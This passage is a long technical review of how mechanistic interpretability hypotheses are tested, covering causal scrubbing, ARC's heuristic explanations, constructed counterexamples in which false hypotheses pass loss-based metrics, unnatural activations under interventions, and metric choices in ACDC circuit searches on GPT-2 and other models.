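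The same commenter argued that generalisation is instead a reason to look beyond the average loss. A heuristic that fires on some inputs without changing the average loss may determine how the model behaves on other data, and a leftover memorised circuit may be harmless on the validation set but very harmful elsewhere. The commenter expected such cases to be fairly common, because a general solution does more than a narrow dataset requires and may include checks for exceptions that the dataset hardly contains. A researcher who discards everything that leaves the average loss unchanged would miss those checks and might wrongly conclude that the model's solution is narrow.

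How much of this a loss test misses depends on the ablation. Suppose a heuristic moves the output up or down by 1, equally often, on 10% of inputs. On half of those inputs the push is the correction the rest of the model needs, and on the other half no correction is needed. The model's squared loss is 0.05. Deleting the heuristic also gives 0.05, so it appears not to matter. Resampling it gives 0.15, because the pushes no longer match the inputs that need them. Causal scrubbing resamples, so it would detect this heuristic.

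More generally, if a term with mean zero adds to the output, the squared loss after resampling the term exceeds the loss after deleting it by the term's variance. If neither treatment changes the loss, the term is zero. Running both tests therefore shows how large an omitted term is without comparing outputs, but it doesn't show what the term will do on other data.

For instance, suppose that in a new dataset for the interference example, x1 and x2 are each nonzero on 1% of inputs, as before, but always on the same inputs, with their signs still independent. The interference then appears on one input in 100, and the loss rises from 4 to 400. A researcher who had confirmed the hypothesis on the old data and treated the interference as noise of fixed size would predict a loss of 4, while one who had kept the formula 2·x1·x2 could calculate 400.

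This counts against the claim that understanding random interference doesn't help to predict generalisation. The interference was unstructured only because the two variables were independent in the original data. The researcher could have told from the output distance of 8 that the hypothesis left something out, but an interference term with the same variance that stayed small on the new data would have given the same distance. Neither expected loss nor output distance distinguishes between these cases.

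The reader of Redwood Research's appendix had imagined a model that fits a sine curve, tested on labels that don't follow the curve. Redwood Research replied that researchers can choose which function to average, and that if they want to explain why the model approximates a sine, they should average |sin(x) − model(x)|, not the error against those labels. The reader answered that this requires knowing beforehand that the model computes a sine, which someone studying an opaque model doesn't know.

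Explaining the loss also becomes trivial for a model that makes no errors, because its loss is 0 on every input. Causal scrubbing lets researchers replace the function they are explaining with any other that has the same values, so they could use the constant 0, which includes no part of the network. The appendix acknowledges this and describes causal scrubbing as a check on whether an interpretation is faithful, not as a way to ensure that it is mechanistic.

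### Estimating an average from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Redwood Research credits with many of the ideas in one part of its appendix, has developed the fullest defence of explaining an expectation. The defence starts from a rule of thumb that *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes from informal mathematics. Without any information about how X and Y are related, one estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages, and revises the estimate if someone points out a connection.

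Their main example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. The same reasoning gives the same count for pairs that differ by 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The estimate is a reasonable default that a single observation can overturn. In its treatment of interference, Redwood Research likewise assumes that the error term is uncorrelated with everything else until somebody finds a correlation.

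ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation and contrasts it with a proof. A proof about accuracy has to allow for the worst possible interaction between the network's parts, including interactions incidental to the behaviour, and each allowance loosens the guarantee. A heuristic explanation assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. ARC's heuristic estimates for the same transformer came much closer to its true accuracy than those bounds did.

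In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set a standard for such explanations. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The algorithm must work from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

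ARC's account of what an explanation may omit bears directly on the dispute about noise. Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1, with an average output of 0.49, where a naive estimate would be 0.5. Only the first 10 bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that only those 10 bits matter, but not a reason for the 49%, since there is none. The algorithm finds the 49% by running the 1,024 cases, so the unstructured detail enters the estimate through computation rather than through the explanation.

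Like the loss gap, the first version of this standard relied on a single number, which is too easy to match. An explanation could simply state the average. ARC therefore split the input into a context c and a remainder x, and required accurate averages over x for randomly chosen contexts. This is stricter than matching one overall loss and looser than matching each output. If the context were the entire input, there would be nothing left to average, and the algorithm would have to return the network's exact output, which it could do by running the network.

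ARC has since met the standard for one kind of random network, close to Redwood Research's extreme case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of fully connected layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm uses the weights of one particular network and never runs an input through it. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, using cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The estimate of the average output is the mean at the last layer.

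For networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error around 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With two hidden layers, the error was around 1,000 times lower. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling at its most detailed setting. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their method always outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough.

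Their results on rare events strengthen the case for explaining an average in its own right. They changed the network so that its average output was the probability that a value exceeded a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the algorithm kept its relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. Sampling is worse than guessing zero at such probabilities, because the event usually doesn't occur in the sample. Expected loss and output distance, measured on a few thousand inputs, would also miss such an event.

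The guarantees hold only for random networks, however, and interpretability hypotheses are normally about trained ones. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and found the method slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because a partly trained network is no longer random. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random remainder, but they leave this to future work. ARC also doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations, which are inputs for an algorithm and may be as incomprehensible as the network itself.

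### Deciding what counts as noise

To justify leaving something out as noise, a researcher needs a way to tell whether any structure remains to be found. ARC proposes counting surprise in bits. The total is the surprise of the explanation (roughly the number of free choices it contains) plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has 8 inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. The fact that the final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, takes 1 bit to state and reduces the total of explanation length and surprise to about 107 bits. The fact that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true. ARC suggests comparing the total with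 the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Redwood Research's appendix instead proposes an adversary who adds to the hypothesis. Researchers can treat a hypothesis as a set of permitted swaps and combine it with the adversary's additions by allowing only the swaps that both permit. If an addition changes the predicted loss considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the interference example, an adversary could point out that the two halves of the noise term are always equal, which would return the predicted loss from 2 to 4. The proposal was incomplete because the adversary may want to rewrite the network as an equivalent graph of a different shape, and Redwood Research had no general way to combine two such hypotheses. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving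 it.

Adversaries can also make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues consider sums of terms that follow no pattern, where each argument consists of calculating one term. If there are a million terms, each +1 or −1, the default estimate for the sum is 0, and the true sum is usually within 2,000 of it. Someone can move the estimate to 50,000 by correctly calculating 50,000 of the positive terms and presenting only those.

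A debate between two sides doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, so they still average zero. One side presents only +2s and the other only −1s. Each exchange raises the estimate by 1, so after 50,000 exchanges it is again 50,000, although the true sum is still likely within about 3,000 of zero.

Cryptography may also limit a checker that looks only at the finished network. In a 2026 overview of the agenda, a researcher at ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Structure hidden in a network's weights in this way would be indistinguishable from noise. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

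The same overview describes a further aim, to detect when a model has a low loss on a particular input "for the wrong reasons". That would connect an explanation of the average loss to judgements about single inputs, which a loss gap can't provide. According to the researcher, nobody has yet stated this aim as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models get a low loss.

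## Constructed cases where the right answer is known

The dispute over noise is hard to settle on trained networks because nobody knows for certain what they compute. Researchers have therefore also studied functions and small networks that they wrote by hand. They propose a hypothesis they know is false, make the swaps it permits, and check whether the metric rejects it.

### A sine tested against labels of zero

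A reader gave Redwood Research an example in which a network closely fits y = sin(x), but every label in the test data is 0. The researcher finds a hypothesis that seems to recover all of the loss, but a plot then shows that the scrubbed model computes cos(x).

Over whole periods, sin²(x) and cos²(x) both average 0.5, so the squared loss against the zero labels is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. The squared output distance, E[(cos(x) − sin(x))²], is 1, and the cross term is −1. The loss rises on half of the inputs and falls on the other half, by 0.64 on average.

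Even the hypothesis that x is irrelevant passes when judged by expected loss. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing replaces sin(x) with the sine of another random input. When every label is the same, the loss depends only on how often each output value occurs, and random swaps don't change that. The loss stays at 0.5, while the output distance is again 1. Shuffling identical labels has no effect either, so the baseline loss is also 0.5, and loss recovered is 0/0 rather than 100%.

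For this case, Redwood Research suggested the average of |sin(x) − model(x)| as the metric, which rises from 0 to 0.90 when cos(x) replaces sin(x). The metric detects the change, but because the network's own output is sin(x), it is an output distance that uses absolute instead of squared differences. A researcher who doesn't know that the network computes a sine can get the same 0.90 by comparing the scrubbed outputs with the network's original outputs, which are always available.

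### Four digits added in 24 orders

In March 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three co-authors published *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which tests the method on computational graphs they built themselves. They began with a control, a graph that adds four random digits one after another without errors. They tested 24 hypotheses, each with a different order for the additions, using 10,000 random samples per test.

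If the proposed order is wrong, the swaps change the sum. Suppose the graph starts by adding digits one and two, but the researcher believes it starts by adding digits one and three. On the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the hypothesised value of the first step is 4. Scrubbing can then take that step's activation from any input whose first and third digits sum to 4, such as (4, 9, 0, 5). The activation on that input is 13, while the correct value is 3.

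The true order had a scrubbed loss of 0. Swapping the two digits that the graph adds first made no difference, as expected, and the loss grew as the hypothesis got more of the steps wrong. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2, close to the theoretical value of 66. A digit has a variance of 8.25, so the sum of four digits has a variance of 33, and the difference between two unrelated sums has twice that.

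Causal scrubbing can therefore rank hypotheses by how wrong they are. However, because the graph's output is always correct, the loss gap and the output distance are equal under squared error, so the control can't be used to distinguish the metrics.

### A model that returns the wrong bit

The two metrics can give different results only if the model makes mistakes. In the simplest example from the same study, the input is two bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The model always returns the first bit, so it is wrong on two of the four inputs and its mean absolute error is 0.5. The false hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit.

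Under this hypothesis, any input can replace another with the same second bit. The scrubbed model returns the first bit, which is now random, so it is still wrong half the time and the loss stays at 0.5. The measured value was 0.51, which Scheurer and his co-authors attribute to sampling noise. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered, but shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5, so strictly the formula again gives 0/0.

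The mean absolute output distance is 0.5 because the coin flip differs from the model's answer half the time. The per-input loss difference is also 0.5.

| Hypothesis: the model returns | Scrubbed loss | Output distance |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit (true) | 0.5 | 0 |
| The second bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The XOR of the bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Something unrelated to the input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if either bit is 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
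| 1 if both bits are 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The loss is the same for the true hypothesis and three false ones. Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest loss would select another false one, "1 if either bit is 1", whose loss is lower than the model's own. The output distance is zero only for the true hypothesis. Among the false hypotheses, it is smaller for the two that match the model on three of the four inputs than for those that match it on two or have no relation to it.

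### A sum that is always 2 too high

One might expect problems with the XOR model because it performs no better than chance, so Scheurer and his co-authors built a second example with a fairly good model. The input is an array whose last element is +1 or −1, with equal probability, and whose other elements are digits from 0 to 9. The label is the sum of the array. The model computes the sum correctly and then adds 2, so its mean absolute error is 2. With shuffled labels the error is 6.0.

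The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last element, so scrubbing can replace it with the last element of any other array. In half of the cases the replacement has the same value, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, +1 becomes −1, which lowers the output by 2 and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes +1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

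The mean absolute output distance is 1, because half of the outputs move by 2. The per-input loss difference is also 1. Either metric would have shown that the last element matters.

This cancellation depends on how inaccurate the model is. If the model added a smaller constant, the same hypothesis would do worse on the loss, while the output distance would not change.

| Constant added to the sum | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Loss gap | Output distance |
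|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With a constant of 2 or more, the swaps never push the output below the label, so the mean error is the average output minus the average label. Random swaps don't change the average output, so they don't change the mean error either. This fits the study's advice to be cautious with causal scrubbing when a model does badly on the task.

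The result also depends on the loss function. Under squared error, the original loss is 4 and the scrubbed loss is 6, so the hypothesis no longer passes perfectly, and the gap of 2 equals the squared output distance. But shuffled labels give a loss of about 55.5, so loss recovered is still 96%. A researcher could easily mistake the missing 4% for a minor omission, when the hypothesis is wrong about whether an input matters at all.

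### A false hypothesis that raises the score

In the sum example, gains and harms balance exactly. An example in Redwood Research's appendix shows that they don't have to, and that scrubbing can make a model look far better than it is. In each round of a guessing game, the model receives a number and has to give the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version that looks random to anyone who can't compute it. Half of the rounds are easy and half are hard, and the model's input includes which kind each round is.

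| Round | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes. Guessing earns 0.5 points on average in an easy round and loses 5 in a hard one, so the model's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" in hard ones. This strategy gives it an average score of 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing each input with a random one that has the same hypothesised output.

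1. Take a hard round whose correct answer is 1. The hypothesised output is 1.
2. Half of the inputs with that hypothesised output are other hard rounds. On these the model answers "I don't know", which scores 0.
3. The other half are easy rounds in which the model happens to guess 1. That answer is correct for the original hard round and scores 10.
4. Hard rounds therefore average 5 points.
5. In an easy round, half of the replacements are hard rounds, which score 0, and half are easy rounds with the same guess, which average 0.5. Easy rounds therefore average 0.25 points.

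The scrubbed model's average score is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the original model's. The knowledge comes from the hypothesis, which includes the correct answers for hard rounds. The researcher has to compute those answers to choose the swaps, and the swaps then pass them to a model that doesn't have them.

Whether the hypothesis passes depends on how one reads the loss gap. In many ablation experiments, researchers check only whether performance held up, and on that one-sided test a score of 2.625 passes easily. Redwood Research defined the gap as an absolute difference, and on that two-sided test the hypothesis misses by 2.375 points and fails. It also fails on output distance, since half of the model's answers change.

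The two-sided reading protects against a false gain only when nothing offsets it. Suppose each round also contains an unrelated question, on which the model earns 2.375 points through a real mechanism. If the hypothesis leaves out this mechanism, scrubbing reduces those points to zero, and the original and scrubbed totals are both 2.625.

### Identical outputs from different mechanisms

Output distance rejects every false hypothesis above, but it can't reject one that leaves the outputs as they were. Replying to the reader's sine example, Redwood Research described a model with three components:

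f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

A circuit consisting of one of the positive components has an output distance of zero and a loss gap of zero, even though it omits two thirds of the network. Redwood Research compared this to the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, where some heads copy the right name to the output and others serve as their backups.

This circuit even passes two tests that researchers commonly require together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it takes its values from a reference run on another input, and necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. Here the omitted components contribute sin(x′) − sin(x′) = 0 when their values come from another input x′, so the circuit is sufficient. Without the circuit, the rest of the network outputs sin(x) − sin(x) = 0, so the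 circuit is also necessary.

If the two omitted components take their values from different inputs, the output changes to sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x″), and its mean squared distance from sin(x) is 1. Separate draws would therefore expose the omission with either metric, whereas it stays hidden under Redwood Research's convention of using one random draw for all the irrelevant inputs to a node. Redwood Research rejects separate draws in its appendix, partly because the scrubbed inputs would lose correlations that the network may need. Deleting only the negative component also exposes the omission, because the output then doubles.

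A related problem is that a hypothesis can be true but vague. Quicksort and mergesort are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input, even though they compute it differently. If a hypothesis represents part of a network as a single node that sorts, causal scrubbing can confirm that the part sorts but not which algorithm it uses.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates this with a graph that compares two digits from 1 to 9 and returns true or false. The hypothesis replaces the graph's steps with one simpler formula that gives the same result for all such digits. Its scrubbed loss was 0, as was that of the full description, compared with 0.49 for random labels. A commenter pointed out that the two formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign. A researcher who mistook the simpler formula for the actual mechanism could therefore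 make wrong predictions on other data, and no output metric on the test set would have revealed the error.

The remedy is a more specific hypothesis. Another commenter noted that if the researcher breaks quicksort into several nodes and the network really uses mergesort, causal scrubbing does reject the hypothesis. Even then, the test compares only final outputs. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives the extreme case of a network with a constant output, for which a hypothesis can include any intermediate steps and still pass. Jenner's alternative checks each step of the hypothesis against the network's activations, but it needs an explicit translation from activations to hypothesised values, which researchers would usually have to learn from data.

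Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, listed every possible circuit in it, and ran each circuit as if it were a separate network. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

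A finer metric might rule out some of the 85 circuits, because Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits' answers and not their exact outputs. It couldn't reduce the number of readings per circuit, because all readings of a circuit describe the same neurons with the same activations, so they get the same score on every output metric.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who claims the problem disappears at scale would have to show why. They also doubt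 that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since many candidates differ by only a node or so.

### Stricter tests of the same hypothesis

The permitted swaps do change the model's outputs under the false hypotheses about XOR, the sum and the hash game, so a better summary of the results is enough to catch them. The simplest is the loss on each input, which *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends over the average. According to its footnotes, people at Redwood Research had also begun to look at individual losses.

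Per-input loss still can't detect an output that moves to the opposite side of its label, such as −sin(x) in the example with labels of zero, where the squared output distance is 2. One commenter suggested a signed-rank test, which ranks the per-input changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. This test wouldn't help with the sum, where increases and decreases are equally common and equally large.

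In the same discussion, one of the people who wrote up causal scrubbing regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. They preferred to say that it computes a strong prediction of the hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average unchanged. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, which is how the false hypotheses above pass. The commenter then asked why researchers should make all the permitted swaps at random when they could pick the ones that make the hypothesis look worst.

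The commenter thought this was equivalent to letting an adversary add to the hypothesis, which the appendix proposes. A second commenter replied that choosing the single most damaging swap is a different and more aggressive test, and the constructed cases support this.

| Case | Original model | Random swaps | Most damaging addition by an adversary | Most damaging swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (loss) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
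| Sum plus 2 (loss) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hash game (score) | 0.25 | 2.625 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

For XOR, the adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Scrubbing must then keep the first bit on the inputs 01 and 11, where the model is always wrong, but can still randomise it on 00 and 10, where the model is always right. The predicted loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which shows that the original hypothesis left something out. In the hash game, the adversary only has to add that the kind of round matters. Scrubbing then can't replace hard rounds with easy ones, and the predicted score falls from 2.625 to the true 0.25.

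The adversary fails on the sum because, whatever it adds, random swaps keep +1 and −1 equally common in the last position. The output also never falls below the label, so the mean absolute error is always exactly 2. Choosing the worst swaps instead of random ones works, because the researcher can put +1 in the last position every time. Arrays that ended in −1 then have an error of 4, which raises the average to 3.

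One of the study's authors agreed that picking the worst swaps would prevent cancellation, but expected a maximum to be less smooth than an average and less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. Picking the worst swaps also heavily penalizes hypotheses that leave out noise. In the interference example, where the noise term is usually 0 and occasionally ±200, the worst permitted swap sets it to +200 on every input, and the loss goes from 4 to 40,000. The output distance is only 8.

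Redwood Research guesses that rejecting every false explanation is computationally intractable, and prefers to treat an explanation as an argument that a later finding can overturn. In its main post on causal scrubbing, it says that the test isn't strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses.

### Swaps that create unnatural activations

All of these remedies assume that a swap reveals something about how the network normally works. But *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that an intervention can produce the expected output by a route the network never uses in normal operation.

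Part of the trouble is that resampling can combine activation values that each occur on some real input but never occur together. Suppose that a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching of single coordinates will leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates.

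Leaving the range is often harmless, for instance if the change is in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues construct a network in which three hidden units feed into a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Each class has two natural activation patterns.

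| Activation pattern | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, pattern 1 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, pattern 2 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either pattern | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, pattern 1, shifted towards A | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, pattern 2, shifted towards A | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each B pattern, which is a common way to test whether a direction in activation space encodes a class. Both shifted patterns get a positive score, so the test appears to confirm the hypothesis. The shifted scores, 0.5 and 0.25, are the same two values as the natural scores for class A, so comparing average outputs would reveal no discrepancy.

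In one of the two cases, though, the whole score comes from the third hidden unit, which is inactive on every natural pattern. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. When they move the shifted pattern to the nearest point between the natural A patterns, the third unit becomes inactive and the score returns to zero. The original score therefore depended on a unit that plays no role in recognising class A.

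The second construction extends the network with a context variable and a third class, C. When the intervention activates the third hidden unit, the network predicts class A if the context variable is below 0.75 and class C above that. Without the intervention, it never predicts C while the variable is below 1. The change therefore appears only when the variable is between 0.75 and 1, and a test set that keeps it below 0.75 would not reveal the change through the average loss, the output distance or the worst input.

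Grant and colleagues also recommend checking inside the network by reporting units that become active only under the intervention, moving altered activations back towards natural ones to see whether the effect survives, and varying the context. They also tried training the intervention to stay close to natural activations. On a synthetic task, a measure of distance from the natural distribution fell from 0.043 to 0.024, while accuracy on the interventions barely changed (0.981 against 0.977). The method reduces all departures from natural activations without identifying the harmful ones, for which they found no reliable test.

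They did find unnatural activations in practice, with three popular kinds of intervention, but they stress that this doesn't make those experiments' conclusions wrong. How often the other failures occur is just as uncertain. The study of synthetic graphs makes no claim about how likely cancellation is in trained networks. Its examples need a model with substantial errors, which language models have on ordinary text because the next word is often unpredictable. They also need swaps whose gains and harms happen to balance, and a hand-built example can't show how often that happens in real networks.

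## Circuit searches in trained language models with different metrics

Researchers don't know the correct circuits in trained language models, so they can't check a metric against them, but they can change the metric and see whether a search returns a different circuit or a published circuit gets a different score. Most of these experiments use GPT-2 small and a few narrow tasks, especially indirect object identification (the sentences about Mary and John).

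### How ACDC removes edges

To find a circuit by hand, a researcher disables one connection after another and checks which ones matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates this step. ACDC starts with the whole computational graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge by replacing its activation with the one from a matched "corrupted" prompt. For the Mary and John sentences, the corrupted prompt uses three different names, so neither name is the obvious continuation.

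Write G for the original model, H for the circuit so far and H − e for that circuit without edge e. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

KL(G ‖ H − e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where KL is the average divergence over the prompts and τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The rule limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so small losses can add up. In one run with τ = 0.095, the finished circuit was 1.2 nats from the original model, about 13 times the threshold.

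Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence partly because it works for any task in which the model predicts the next token, and doesn't require choosing a correct label or a wrong token. It is also never negative, so a circuit can't score better than the full model. They called it the least flawed metric they had tried, but warned that results varied too much between tasks to support a general conclusion about the best method.

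### Logit difference as a search target

Several earlier circuit studies had used logit difference, so Conmy and colleagues also tried it in ACDC's rule, in three versions.

| Aim | ACDC removes an edge if |
|---|---|
| High performance | The logit difference falls by less than τ |
| Same performance as the model | The gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's grows by less than τ |
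| Small steps | The logit difference moves by less than τ in either direction |

Matching the model's performance was unstable. During a single run of an early version of ACDC on the Mary and John task, the circuit's logit difference went as low as 1.5 and as high as 5.0. The hand-found circuit's value was 3.55. (Another appendix of the same paper gives 3.24 for that circuit and 4.11 for the full model.)

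The instability comes from ACDC's rule for removing components. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.55 and a component adds 1.0 to the circuit's. If the circuit is at 5.0, removing the component brings it to 4.0, which is closer to 3.55, so ACDC removes it. If the circuit is at 3.0, removing the component brings it to 2.0, which is further from 3.55, so ACDC keeps it. Whether ACDC keeps a component therefore depends on when it tests that component.

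Searches that aim for high performance can discard components that lower it. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Removing one raises the logit difference, so the search rule always allows it. These searches did not recover the negative heads at any threshold, and they produced small circuits with logit differences above 15, several times the model's own.

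KL divergence penalises removing a negative head because the outputs change, but in practice the penalty was small. At τ = 0.0575, the KL search found nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit, but no negative name movers. The negative name movers appeared only at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained heads the original study had not reported.

KL divergence also depends on the probabilities of tokens other than the two names. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.05, and a circuit halves both and spreads the probability this frees up over other words. The logit difference stays at 2.48, matching the full model, while the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. This mismatch should count against a hypothesis about how the model completes the sentence, but not against one about how it picks between the two names.

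The hypothesis being tested depends partly on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recommends zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that the output should be a name. Mean ablation over sentences of the same form preserves the information that the output should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

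### Recovering circuits that people had found by hand

To compare metrics more systematically, Conmy and colleagues ran each search at many thresholds and checked how well it recovered circuits from earlier studies. At each threshold, they recorded the share of the known circuit's edges that the search kept and the share of all other edges that it kept. The area under the curve plotting the first share against the second is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

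On the Mary and John task, KL divergence gave the best recovery curve. Logit difference was worse, and the small-steps version, which uses the absolute change in logit difference, was worse still. The comparison used only 50 prompts from a single sentence template.

The other two language tasks were Greater-Than and Docstring. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and the metric is the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. In Docstring, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the metric is a logit difference. Conmy and colleagues also tested two older methods. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient.

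| Search method | Task | Area with KL | Area with task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| ACDC | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| ACDC | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Mary and John | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Greater-Than | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Docstring | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| HISP | Mary and John | 0.789 | 0.836 |
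| HISP | Greater-Than | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| HISP | Docstring | 0.805 | 0.821 |

KL divergence did much better than the task metric on two of the three tasks with ACDC, but slightly worse on all three with HISP. The evidence for using KL divergence is therefore stronger for searches that remove edges one at a time, where overshooting can build up, than for circuit searches in general.

Conmy and colleagues describe Docstring as the exception, a task on which ACDC worked better with logit difference. But the areas in the table are nearly equal, with KL slightly higher, when they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts. When they used zeros instead, logit difference was slightly higher, at 0.929 compared with 0.906 for KL.

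The Docstring results also cast doubt on the reference circuits.

| Circuit for Docstring | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL search, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Logit difference search, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| KL search, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found reference | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The smallest circuit found using KL divergence closely resembles the hand-found one, and both favour a wrong argument name on average. A search that recovers the hand-found circuit well has therefore found a circuit that doesn't do the task. Its discoverers had listed the edges they thought most important, but lacked the software to test them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

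Even when the mechanism is known, the right set of edges depends on the ablation. Two of the test networks were tiny transformers compiled from written programs instead of trained. ACDC recovered their circuits with areas under the curve of 0.679 and 0.200 when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* traces the discrepancy in one of these networks to an edge that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in another prompt's activation changes nothing, but replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information. When the reference circuit contained only the edges that matter under swapping, ACDC and both older methods recovered it perfectly.

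In larger models, two good circuits can also differ greatly. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC with KL divergence to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token that appeared earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. They varied how common the words were and ran three searches for each condition, drawing new words for each search.

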